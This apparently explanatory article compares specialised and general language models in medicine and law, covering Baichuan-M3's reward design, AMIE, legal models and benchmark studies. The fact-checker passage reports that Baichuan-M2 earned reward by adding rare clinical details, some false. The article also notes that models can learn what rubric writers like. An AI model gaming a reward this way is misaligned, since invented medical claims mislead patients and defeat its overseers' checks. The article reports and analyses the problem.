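$$A = \frac{\gamma R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R$ is the reward for the whole conversation and $\gamma$ is 1 for a faultless exchange and lower for a faulty one. A positive $A$ makes the behaviour more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

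Suppose a conversation scores 0.70 in a group with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A faultless exchange in that conversation gets a training signal of +1. A repeated question, with $\gamma$ at about 0.1, gets (0.1 × 0.70 − 0.60)/0.10, or about −5.3. Training therefore strongly discourages the repetition, even though the conversation scored above average. A stiffly worded question, with $\gamma$ at 0.9, still gets +0.3.

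Baichuan also built a fact checker, because M2 had tended to gain points by adding rare clinical details, some of them false. A small model splits each answer into separate claims, such as the usual dose of a drug. Another program searches medical guidelines and similar sources, and marks each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. Searching for every claim would be too slow, so the system reuses earlier verdicts on the same or similar claims. A reused verdict can be wrong when two claims differ only in the dose.

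The penalty for bad claims, $R_{\text{fact}}$, runs from 0 to −1. It gives more weight to claims that are central to the answer, and it groups paraphrases together so that the model cannot dilute a mistake by repeating something true. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{fact}}$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is close to 0 when the task reward is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. Baichuan wanted the model to learn to reason first, because a strict penalty from the start can teach it to write short, overly cautious answers.

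Oddly, this means a more complete answer can end up with a lower reward than a less complete one with the same share of bad claims. If half of each answer's claims, by weight, are bad, an answer with a task reward of 0.95 ends up with about 0.45, while one with a task reward of 0.70 keeps almost all of it. The results suggest that this did little harm in practice, since the share of refuted claims fell by nearly half.

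Rewards for different tasks can pull a model's weights in conflicting directions, so Baichuan used reinforcement learning to train separate copies for clinical interviewing, health advice, and general reasoning and instruction following. These copies then acted as teachers for a single student model.

The student first learned from answers the teachers had already written. If a teacher gave the next word a probability of 40% and the student gave it 25%, training raised the student's probability. Once it reached 40%, training stopped adjusting it, which kept the student from copying one recorded answer too closely. The student then wrote its own answers and was trained both to earn the task rewards and to stay close to the teachers. This stage favours choosing one good course of action over blending several. For example, if one teacher would ask a further question and another would give advice,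 a blend could do both badly.

### How well Baichuan-M3 did

Baichuan published these results for M3 and for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting:

| Model | HealthBench | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| M3 without the fact training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

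On the hard subset of HealthBench, M3 scored 44.4 and GPT-5.2-High scored 42.0. Training M3 for factual accuracy seems worthwhile, since it removed nearly half of the refuted claims and lowered its HealthBench score by only about one point.

M3's lead over general models is less secure. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5 with reasoning scored 67.2 on HealthBench and 46.2 on the hard subset, both higher than M3's scores. Baichuan may have set up the test differently, or GPT-5.2 may do worse on it than GPT-5. Either way, a lead of about two points over GPT-5.2 does not establish that M3 had passed the best general models. GPT-6 Astra's lower score does not establish this either, because its answers were shorter.

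M3 and GPT-5.2-High are nearly equal in factual accuracy. M3 has the lowest overall error rate, at 3.5%, because Baichuan counts an uncertain claim as half an error. GPT-5.2-High's rate by the same formula is about 3.8%, but it made slightly fewer claims that the checker refuted outright. The checker is also a more careful version of the one used to penalise M3 during training, so M3 was trained to satisfy a similar checker.

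Baichuan's task reward is similarly close to HealthBench's own scoring. Let $P$ be the total of a rubric's positive points, $N$ the size of its negative points and $s$ the HealthBench score. Then

$$R_{\text{task}} = \frac{P s + N}{P + N}$$

In the headache example, $P$ is 16, $N$ is 9 and $s$ is 2/16, which gives 0.44 again. $P$ and $N$ are fixed for a given rubric, so the answer with the higher HealthBench score always gets the higher training reward. M3's training used different rubrics from HealthBench's but the same kind of test.

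Training this way is legitimate, and it is sensible if the rubrics describe good medical answers. But some of the gain could come from learning what rubric writers like, such as covering many points in one reply. GPT-5.2 may have had a similar advantage from OpenAI's own rubrics.

ScanBench, Baichuan's own benchmark, is more relevant to consultations. It has 303 cases in which a model interviews a simulated patient, chooses tests and makes a diagnosis. Each case has a checklist of about 29 facts to establish, and GPT-4.1 judges which ones the model covered. M3 scored 74.9 for interviewing, 12.4 points more than GPT-5.2-High and over 20 more than the doctors assessed on the same benchmark. It also came first in choosing tests, with 72.1, and in diagnosis, with 74.4.

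The difference was even larger for questions about danger signs, where M3 scored 75.8, the general Qwen3-235B came next with 48.3, and the doctors scored 40.1. The doctors all had at least five years of experience at major hospitals, so it seems unlikely that they missed most of the dangers. The checklist probably rewards thoroughness, and an experienced doctor may stop asking once the answer seems clear. Stopping early may be good judgement, though in some consultations it may be a fault.

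ScanBench also follows nearly the same stages as M3's training, so it favours M3. Even so, M3's lead of 12.4 points in interviewing is much larger than its 1.8-point lead on HealthBench, where nobody answers the model's questions, as one would expect if training with simulated patients teaches a model to interview. This is good evidence that such training works on simulated patients, but much weaker evidence that it works on real ones. M3's weights are public, so outside researchers can repeat the tests with different cases.

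### AMIE's move to a general model

The first version of Google's AMIE, a system for diagnostic conversations, was another model trained for consultations. Its developers used self-play, in which a language model plays both doctor and patient. A critic gave feedback on the simulated doctor's performance, and the developers used the improved conversations for further fine-tuning.

In a trial published in *Nature* in 2025, actors playing patients held text consultations with AMIE, a specialised medical model, and with primary care doctors. AMIE did better than the doctors on most measures. The result was impressive, but the trial did not test whether a general model of the same generation, with suitable instructions, would have done just as well.

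Later versions of AMIE suggest that general models caught up with specialised ones, at least well enough for Google's purposes. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) used Google's general Gemini model as the base for a system of several cooperating agents. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE with real patients before urgent care appointments, using Gemini 2.5 Pro "without any domain-specific fine-tuning".

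The researchers did not have to stop any of the conversations for safety reasons, and patients' attitudes to AI improved after they used AMIE. Doctors received the transcript and a summary. AMIE's weights were not specialised, but its instructions and conversation phases were designed for medical history-taking, so the product was specialised.

A team that had already trained a successful consultation model used a general one when it reached the clinic, which counts against the case for specialised weights. A fine-tuned Gemini might have done better, so the change does not prove that self-play had stopped helping. But it suggests that the remaining benefit was not worth the trouble, or at least not essential.

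### Legal companies start training again

In law, companies have recently been moving back towards specialised models. General models had overtaken Harvey's original system by 2025, but Harvey was training models again by the middle of 2026. *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5* (Morano, 2026) reports that Harvey and a partner, Applied Compute, fine-tuned GLM-5.1, an open general model. The share of rubric criteria that the model met on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, which was higher than the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at very high reasoning settings.

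The legal training added six points to GLM-5.1's score, a gain that may matter more than it seems because a lawyer cares whether the whole document is right. If a piece of work had 20 criteria and the model met each one independently, the chance of meeting all 20 would rise from $0.853^{20}$, about 4%, to $0.913^{20}$, about 16%. Real criteria are not independent, so this is only an illustration.

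Harvey wrote the benchmark and had an incentive to train for tasks like those in it. Vals AI (2026), a testing company, runs the benchmark on tasks that Harvey has not made public. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 1.67% on those tasks in November and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 4.17%. Scores this low were probably calculated more strictly than as the share of criteria met, so they are probably not comparable with Harvey's 91.3%.

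In August, Harvey introduced Tenet, a model for long legal tasks that it trained from another open model, Kimi K3. Legaltech News' *Harvey Introduces Tenet, Its First Post-Trained AI Model for Legal* (2026) describes the results as competitive with frontier models, a more modest claim than the one for GLM-5.1.

In *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* (2026), Thomson Reuters says it built Thomson from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens. About a third of the tokens came from professional documents, including the company's own, a third from synthetic examples of professional tasks, and a third from general material. Thomson Reuters then trained the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely, and reinforcement learning improved its handling of long research tasks. Kardos-Nyheim instead says the base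 model was Snowdon, from a laboratory that Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London founded together. Both accounts could be right if Snowdon is itself based on Qwen.

Partner-level lawyers spent months writing rubrics for hard research questions. A good answer might need 15 components, while a plausible but incomplete one might contain nine. Others chose between pairs of answers. Kardos-Nyheim warns that experts often disagree, and that a model trained on their raw judgements would learn an average of incompatible standards. The company therefore measured agreement continuously and treated a drop in agreement as a sign that the task was badly specified.

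Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, published these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 0.823 | 0.818 | 0.843 | 0.832 |
| PrBench Legal Hard | 0.352 | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.333 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.555 | 0.781 |
| Following instructions | 0.914 | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.885 |
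| Reasoning | 0.684 | 0.737 | 0.748 | 0.589 |
| Coding | 0.399 | 0.598 | 0.500 | 0.414 |
| Long documents | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.703 |

Thomson came first on one of the three legal tests. This is a strong result for a model its developers describe as a fraction of its rivals' size, but not a clear victory. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) points out that GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode. GPT-5.6 had already been out for three weeks when Thomson Reuters published the comparison.

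Kardos-Nyheim treats the score for following instructions as the best evidence that legal training did not narrow the model. The table cannot show this, because it leaves out the base model, which may have followed instructions equally well before the training. However, according to the technical report, *Thomson* (2026), the training improved performance outside the main fields, which surprised the developers.

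On 53 research questions written by the company's own experts, Thomson scored 0.83 for factuality, the share of claims that the cited sources supported. Two leading general models scored 0.65 and 0.68. But Thomson could search two of the company's legal services, Westlaw and Practical Law, while the general models could search only the open web.

LawNext asked how general models performed with the same access. Joel Hron, chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, said that four models scored between 0.81 and 0.91 overall, and that Thomson scored 0.89. These scores also cover qualities such as conciseness, so they cannot be compared directly with 0.83. They still suggest that most of Thomson's advantage came from the legal database, and at least one other model did better with it.

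Cost may be a better argument for Thomson than accuracy. Gillin (2026), in *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work*, reports that Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million over two years on people and computing, but only about $450,000 on the final training run. A company that has prepared its data and rubrics can therefore repeat the training fairly cheaply when a better open model appears. Kardos-Nyheim says the team has changed Thomson's base model many times. This partly answers the objection that specialised models soon fall behind, although they can improve only as fast as the open models they are built on.

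Thomson Reuters is first using its Thomson model to review large numbers of documents and put the findings in a table, which is closer to Lawma's classification tasks than to advising a client. The company still uses outside frontier models for other work in the same product.

LawFuel's *Ivo Becomes The First Legal AI Company to Publish a Free Open-Source* (2026) announced Ivo Sage, a free model trained for long contract tasks, which outsiders can download and test. In September, OpenAI introduced Astra for Law, which adapts a general model instead. According to *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026), it combines GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work. Harvey is among the customers that can build on it, so Harvey can offer a frontier model set up for law while it continues to train its own.

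## How much of the gap comes from the base model

A specialised model can be better than its base model and still worse than the best general model, so both sides can be right about the same result. Let $B$ be the base model's score on a test, $S$ the specialised model's and $F$ the frontier model's. The specialised model then trails by

$$F - S = (F - B) - (S - B)$$

A frontier model's lead over a specialised model equals its lead over the base model minus what the specialised training added. In Google's exam results for MedGemma 27B, o3 led the Gemma base by 18.4 points and medical training added 12.8, leaving MedGemma 5.6 points behind. Supporters of general models cite the remaining 5.6-point gap, while supporters of specialised models cite the 12.8-point gain.

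The disagreement is therefore about how large the second bracket is compared with the first, and settling it requires a test that includes the base model.

### Medical models against their bases in 2024

Two studies from 2024 suggested that medical training added very little. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared each of seven medical models with its base model, a version of Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral 7B, on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the medical models had been trained further on articles from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research.

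Jeong and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had overstated how well the medical models did. Developers often gave both models the same prompt, which might suit only one of them, and counted any lead as a win. The researchers instead tried up to 110 prompts for each model on each dataset, combining 11 layouts with ten sets of three worked examples, and kept the prompt that did best on separate validation questions.

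They also checked whether each difference could be due to chance. They made 10,000 new tests of the same size by drawing at random from the original questions, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference in accuracy between the two models on each test. They counted a win for the medical model only if the middle 95% of those differences were all above zero.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, gives percentages that work out to 11 wins, 44 ties and 34 losses for the medical models in 89 comparisons. Without worked examples, the medical models won 8. That number rose to 66 when the researchers chose the prompt to suit the medical model and counted any lead as a win.

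Small changes to a prompt could affect the results. On one dataset, Clinical Camel, a medical model built on Llama 2 70B, did best when the word "Question" was in bold and followed by an equals sign, while Llama 2 did best with hash marks and a colon. When each model used its own prompts, Clinical Camel won none of its 11 comparisons with Llama 2 and lost four. When both used Clinical Camel's prompts, it won six and lost none.

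This is a good reason to distrust developers' own comparisons from that period, but weaker evidence that medical training did harm. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to answer with one of the option letters, losses fell from 34 to 13 and ties rose to 66. Many of the losses therefore seem to come from badly formatted answers rather than worse medical knowledge.

The researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each dataset. The medical models then won 54% of the exam comparisons and lost none, although their average lead was only 1.6 percentage points. On questions about hospital notes, 91% of comparisons were ties. Medical pretraining probably added a little exam knowledge and not much else that these tests could measure. One likely reason is that general training data often includes PubMed, so the base models may already have been trained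 on many of the same articles.

### Clinical cases and hospital records

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, expected the medical models to win. They chose material that these models had probably not seen during fine-tuning, including 140 case questions from the medical journal JAMA and 347 from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Another test asked models to recognise when a long patient record did not contain the answer. Some of the results, as percentages correct, were:

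| Model | Type | JAMA cases | NEJM cases | Recognising missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | general | 65.0 | 74.6 | 91.7 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | medical | 66.4 | 74.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | general | 57.1 | 64.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | medical | 17.9 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | general | 45.7 | 43.5 | not tested |
| Med42 70B | medical | 52.9 | 56.5 | not tested |

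The two 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models did about equally well on the cases, but the medical one was much worse at recognising when information was missing. This is a serious weakness in a consultation because patients usually leave something out.

OpenBioLLM 8B performed very poorly. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that smaller models lose more general ability because the same amount of training changes their weights more. But the comparison was also unequal. According to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM 8B started from the raw Llama 3 8B, whereas OpenBioLLM 70B started from the version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Dorfner and colleagues compared both with the instruction-following versions, so the 8B gap also reflects training by Meta that OpenBioLLM 8B never had. Against the raw Llama 3 8B, it tied on eight of Jeong's 13 datasets, lost on four and won on one.

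Med42 is an exception to the claim in the study's title. It beat Llama 2 Chat by 13 points on the NEJM cases, even though it also started from a base model without Meta's chat training. Its training included medical exam questions and general conversations as well as medical literature, which may explain why it did better than models trained mostly on articles.

The journal cases were freely available online, so some models may have been trained on them. This would not explain why the medical models did worse, because any cases used to train a base model would also be part of the training of the medical model built on it.

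### What Medmarks found

The medical models tested in Medmarks, a benchmark suite that Warner and colleagues published in May 2026, did better. The first part of the suite has 19 benchmarks that a program can mark. The second has 11 with open-ended answers, most of which model judges mark. Medmarks leaves out older medical models, including all those from the two 2024 studies, because both the models and their bases were badly out of date.

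Medmarks ranks models by win rate. On benchmark $d$, let $W_d(m)$ be the share of the other models that model $m$ outscores, with a tie counting as half. If the benchmark has $N_d$ questions, the overall win rate is

$$\frac{\sum_d \log(N_d)\, W_d(m)}{\sum_d \log(N_d)}$$

The logarithm stops the largest benchmarks from dominating. A benchmark with 12,800 questions counts about twice as much as one with 100.

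These are the results for five medical models and their bases on the 19 program-marked benchmarks. The last column compares the processor time that each medical model needed with the time its base needed:

| Medical model | Base model | Base's win rate | Medical model's win rate | Change | Processor time relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 | +0.057 | 8.8 times |
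| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 | +0.041 | 6.5 times |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 | +0.052 | 8.2 times |
| AntAngelMed | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 | +0.035 | 4.0 times |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 | −0.005 | 0.6 times |

The win rates come from the paper's text and its full ranking. A shorter table in the paper has different win rates for some models. It lists AntAngelMed at 0.489 and Ling Flash at 0.487, which would reduce AntAngelMed's gain to almost nothing, so that gain is the least certain of the four. A newer version of MedGemma 4B scored 0.376, slightly below the original.

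Four of the five medical models improved on their bases, a much better record than in 2024. Better training may be partly responsible, but the comparison was also easier on them in two ways. Warner and colleagues mostly used existing prompts and did not search for the best one for each model. They also wrote a lenient marking program, because small and medical models often ignored instructions about answer format. Lenient marking would have removed many of the losses that Jeong and colleagues counted.

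Every medical model that improved used at least four times as much processor time as its base, probably because it wrote out more reasoning before answering. Baichuan-M3, whose base already reasoned at length, took less time and did not improve. Some of the gains may therefore come from longer reasoning rather than more medical knowledge, though the times are rough because the researchers did not optimise the software for every model.

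Two general models in Medmarks scored higher in their reasoning versions than in their ordinary ones, by 0.027 for Qwen3 30B (0.559 against 0.532) and by 0.051 for Olmo 3.1 32B. Reasoning could therefore account for between half and nearly all of Baichuan-M2's gain of 0.052. Warner and colleagues give a similar warning about Baichuan-M2, and judging by the processor times, it seems to apply to MedGemma and AntAngelMed as well.

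The best evidence for medical training comes from the open-ended benchmarks. Baichuan-M3 scored 0.568 on these and its base model scored 0.516, even though both models reason. The gain fits M3's training, which taught it to interview patients and give advice. M3 came third of the 12 models tested, behind GPT-5.2 (0.639) and GPT-5.1 (0.624) but ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.500).

M3 had an advantage on HealthBench, one of the open-ended benchmarks, because the benchmark's scoring closely resembles M3's training reward. Warner and colleagues also found that M3 seemed to have lost the ability to use tools such as a calculator, possibly because of its training.

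Medmarks consists mostly of single-turn questions, as its developers acknowledge. It includes 107 simulated consultations from the AgentClinic benchmark, but these are a small part of the total. The win rates are therefore weak evidence of how much of the gap in a long interview comes from the base model.

### How much of the gap training closed

The best general model on the program-marked benchmarks was Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with a win rate of 0.663. Gemma 3 27B trailed it by 0.202, and MedGemma 27B recovered 0.041 of that:

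$$\frac{S - B}{F - B} = \frac{0.502 - 0.461}{0.663 - 0.461} = \frac{0.041}{0.202} \approx 0.20$$

Medical training closed about a fifth of the gap, and the remaining 0.161 was due to how far behind the base model was. By the same calculation, MedGemma 4B closed 17% of its gap, AntAngelMed 24% and Baichuan-M2 32%, although that last figure includes any gain from reasoning. Baichuan-M3 closed none of its gap on these benchmarks but closed 42% on the open-ended ones, where GPT-5.2 was the best general model.

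The choice of base model mattered more than the medical training. The five base models' scores range from 0.321 to 0.603, a spread of 0.282, about five times the largest gain from training. The medical models rank in the same order as their bases, though Baichuan-M2 and AntAngelMed are practically tied. MedGemma 27B did only as well as the general Qwen3 8B, which has less than a third as many parameters.

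"A fifth" is only a rough estimate, because a win rate measures how many rivals a model beats, not by how much. Suppose five models score 60, 61, 62, 63 and 90 on a benchmark. If training raises the weakest model from 60 to 63.5, it beats three of its four rivals and its win rate rises from 0 to 0.75. That closes three quarters of its win-rate gap with the leader, but only 3.5 of the 30 points between their scores. Where scores are further apart, a large improvement might not change the win rate at all.

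A model's win rate also depends on which models it is compared with. Eight of the 71 entries in the Medmarks ranking are versions of Qwen3 30B, some of which differ only in the numerical precision of their weights. A small improvement that moves a model above all eight on one benchmark raises its win rate there by 8/70, or 0.11, more than any medical model in the table gained overall.

Ordinary accuracy scores give a very different result for the same pair of models. In Google's tests, MedGemma 27B closed about 70% of the gap between Gemma and o3 on exam questions, 36% in simulated interviews based on exam cases and 70% in those based on hospital records. These figures probably overstate how much of the gap it closed, because Google chose the tests and o3 is older than Gemini 3 Pro, but training could still close well over half the gap on some tasks. For this pair, training closed between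 a fifth and 70% of the gap, depending on the test, the measure and the frontier model.

### How specialised models age

The share also falls whenever a stronger general model comes out, even though the specialised model hasn't changed. The newest OpenAI model in Medmarks is GPT-5.2, and later models such as GPT-6 Astra have probably widened the gap for every base model in the table.

The general model Qwen3 30B scores slightly higher than the medical model Baichuan-M2 on the benchmarks marked by a program (0.559 against 0.552), just as the general Llama 3.1 overtook older medical models of its own size. Baichuan-M2 is built on Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024. Moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised the score by 0.059, slightly more than all of Baichuan's additional training did. Qwen3 30B also needed less processor time.

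On the open-ended benchmarks, Baichuan-M2 still scored higher than Qwen3 30B (0.476 to 0.413) and marginally higher than Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.471). General models had caught up with M2 on questions with a fixed answer, but not on open-ended ones. This is only one pair of models, and M2 was trained on simulated patients with rubrics, which may have kept it competitive for longer than training on exam questions would have.

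Developers can repeat the training on a newer base, as Baichuan did with M3, but the newer and much larger base can account for all of M3's improvement over M2. M3's win rate on the benchmarks marked by a program is 0.046 higher than M2's, while M3's base beats M2's base by 0.103. M3 also did slightly worse than its own base.

Many medical models do not get this update quickly. *HealthContradict*, a benchmark of conflicting biomedical information, tests whether biomedical fine-tuning helps. Its biomedical models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters and are built on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, all released in 2024. Such comparisons can show whether the training improved those base models, but a hospital choosing a model today also needs to know whether a newer general model performs as well as the fine-tuned ones.

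### Whether larger models gain less

If Nori and colleagues are right that early models gained from medical text because they were small, specialised training should add less as base models grow. The Medmarks results loosely fit this, since the smallest model gained the most and the largest gained nothing on the benchmarks marked by a program. But these models come from different developers who used different methods, and a stronger base has less room to improve.

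Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, tested the idea more directly. They took Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on Portuguese web pages. They trained the general version of each model on about 58 billion tokens of unfiltered text, and the specialised versions on 8.4 billion tokens of legal, medical or accounting text selected with a filter.

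Every version was trained with the same amount of computing power. The general models went through their text once, and the specialised models seven times. Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested them on recent Brazilian professional exams, including 478 questions from the bar exam. They expected the benefit of specialising to shrink in larger models, which might have room to learn both general and specialised material.

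Instead of accuracy, they measured perplexity, which depends on the probability $P$ that a model gives to the correct answer letter:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\log_2 P} = \frac{1}{P}$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it 80% has a perplexity of 1.25.

The specialised models had lower perplexity than the general ones at every size and in all three fields. In law, the advantage did not clearly change with size, but larger models learned faster. The 14-billion-parameter legal model reached its best result after 12.6 billion tokens, and the general model of the same size needed 4.3 times as much computing to reach its own best result. For the smallest models, the ratio was 1.6. The larger legal models also forgot less of their general knowledge in English, probably because they needed less training.

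To check whether the filter had simply picked out better-written pages, the researchers gave the models Portuguese exams in other subjects. The general models did better on these, which suggests the legal models had gained from the subject matter. The medical result is less convincing. Medical pages were so scarce that the researchers had to accept any that the filter rated above 1.4 on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 3 for law, which means much of the "medical" text may have had little to do with medicine.

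A model with lower perplexity assigns more probability to the right answers on average, but it may not answer more questions correctly. Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to the correct letter and 55% to a wrong one, and training changes these to 46% and 50%. Perplexity falls from 2.5 to about 2.2, but the model still ranks the wrong letter first. A few very bad guesses can also dominate the average, since a correct letter with a probability of 1% contributes a perplexity of 100.

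The study therefore gives some evidence that specialised training keeps helping as models grow, at least up to 14 billion parameters. Frontier models are probably far larger, and the study's four model sizes are too few to extend the trend that far. The general models it tested were also versions of the same Qwen2.5 bases trained on different web pages, not frontier models.

A base model's original training data may matter more than its size. Qwen2.5 was probably trained on much less Brazilian law than the base models in Jeong's study were on PubMed text, which would explain why further training helped Qwen2.5 but mostly did not help those models. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that further medical training would add knowledge to a model like Llama 3 only if it used material that is not freely available online, such as hospital data or copyrighted papers.

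## What narrow training data does to a model

A specialised model may most need material that its base model has never seen, but learning that material can cause errors on things the model previously got right. The form of the training examples also matters, because thousands of complete questions, each with a complete answer, do not train a model to detect when a client has left something out.

### How one example teaches a habit

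In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn German statutes into questions and answers. Under section 857 of the German Civil Code, for example, possession of a dead person's belongings passes to the heir. One simple question based on this section is which provision governs the inheritance of possession, and the answer is the section number. In a more realistic example, a client who is the sole heir of a dead brother asks whether to wait for court proceedings before getting access to his belongings. The answer, which cites section 857, is that the client does not need to wait.

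A lawyer might first ask whether anyone disputes the inheritance. Suppose that, before training, the model gives a probability of 50% to a word that begins the answer, 30% to a word that begins a question to the client, and 20% to some other word. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability $p_y$ of the recorded word $y$. If $z_k$ is the model's raw score for word $k$, the slope of the training error is

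$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the recorded word and 0 for the others. Training moves each score against the slope, so the answer's score rises by 0.5 for a step of size 1, while the question's falls by 0.3. The new probabilities are about 68%, 18% and 14%.

The question to the client became less likely only because the recorded reply began differently. Real training changes weights that the model also uses for every other client, so the model can learn to answer at once even when the missing fact matters.

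Bashir and colleagues also had a model remove any of the more realistic questions that the statute alone could not answer. This makes the answers more accurate but removes the cases where the right reply is to ask for more information.

The layout of a training example can matter even when the facts stay the same. *LEGALMIDM* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared training a Korean legal model with the relevant statute left out, placed in the question and placed in the answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 64% without the statute, 65% with it in the question and 56% with it in the answer. However, putting the statute in the answer gave the closest match to experts' wording in tasks such as drafting complaints. The multiple-choice test had only 100 questions, so the drop in accuracy could partly be chance.

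### Forgetting and model merging

Training can also weaken skills that the new examples never use. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) cites a 1989 study of it by Michael McCloskey and N. J. Cohen. It happens because ordinary fine-tuning measures errors only on the new examples, so nothing in the training would correct a change to the weights that improved medical answers but ruined arithmetic.

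In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the raw Llama 3.1 8B model on 282 billion tokens of medical literature, guidelines and hospital notes to make a clinical model called GatorTronLlama. It scored 0.22 on a test of following instructions, against 0.53 for Meta's general chat version. Much of that gap reflects chat training that GatorTronLlama never had, because it was built from the raw Llama model, as OpenBioLLM 8B was.

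Their remedy was model merging, which combines the weights of two models without further training. The simplest method averages each clinical weight $\theta_c$ with the matching general weight $\theta_i$:

$$\theta_m = (1-\alpha)\theta_c + \alpha\theta_i$$

If a weight is 0.2 in the clinical model and 0.6 in the general one, an equal merge gives 0.4. This can work because both models come from the same base model, so their weights still correspond.

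Averaging two sets of weights that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an average of length 0.71. Spherical interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc between them and keeps the length at 1. With SLERP set to 0.7 of the way towards the general model, the merged model scored 0.52 for following instructions and averaged 69.7% on medical tests, slightly more than the clinical model (69.0%) or the general one (68.5%). Producing nine merged models took 40 minutes.

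### Gains and side effects in German medicine

The German medical study by Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, is a better test of forgetting, because all three of its models started from versions that already followed instructions. The researchers filtered 7.3 million medical documents out of a large collection of German web pages. They continued each model's pretraining on these documents, then used SLERP to merge it with its original version. The average scores, as percentages correct on German tests, were:

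| Model | Medical exams, before | Medical exams, after | General tests, before | General tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.5 | 47.7 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 65.3 | 60.5 | 63.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 70.1 |

Some of the medical gain came from additional training in German. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen on the same amount of unfiltered German text, less than 1% of which was medical. After merging, this copy's medical average was 3.9 points higher than the original model's, while the medical version's was 6.2 points higher. The medical text still helped, but this result may not carry over to English, in which the base models have had far more training.

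The smaller models also wrote better answers after adaptation. GPT-4.1-mini, the model judge, rated the adapted Qwen above the original in 66% of comparisons. Against the much larger Mistral Small, Qwen's win rate rose from 9% to 31%.

Doll and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 look for faults in 216 answers from each model. The adapted 7-billion-parameter models invented fewer facts, left out less and contradicted themselves less often. They were also wordier, probably because the web documents were long and detailed.

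The worst side effect was language mixing, in which an answer switches languages for no reason. It affected 12 of the original Mistral 7B's answers and 207 of the adapted version's. A German patient would have found nearly every reply hard to read, even though the model's exam scores had risen by almost seven points. Language mixing did not increase in Qwen, so medical training does not have to cause it. The study compared only the original and merged versions, so it is unclear whether the training or the merging caused the increase in Mistral.

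Mistral Small's medical exam scores rose by three points and its fault counts barely changed, yet the judge preferred the original model's answers. Its score on a mathematics test also fell from 65.0% to 56.9%. Doll and colleagues describe the medical models as consistently better than their bases on general tests, but this is true of the two smaller models' averages and not of Mistral Small's. They suspect that the merging method or its settings did not suit a larger model.

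### A medical model that saw jargon everywhere

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested something at which a medical model ought to excel. They compared the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned for medicine. In the first test, the model read a term in a hospital note and picked its definition from five options. In the second, it decided whether a word in a note was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. The percentages correct, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

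| Test | General model | Medical model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition | 76.1 (73.8–78.2) | 74.1 (71.8–76.3) | 20 |
| Recognising jargon | 58.8 (57.0–60.6) | 53.1 (51.3–54.9) | 50 |

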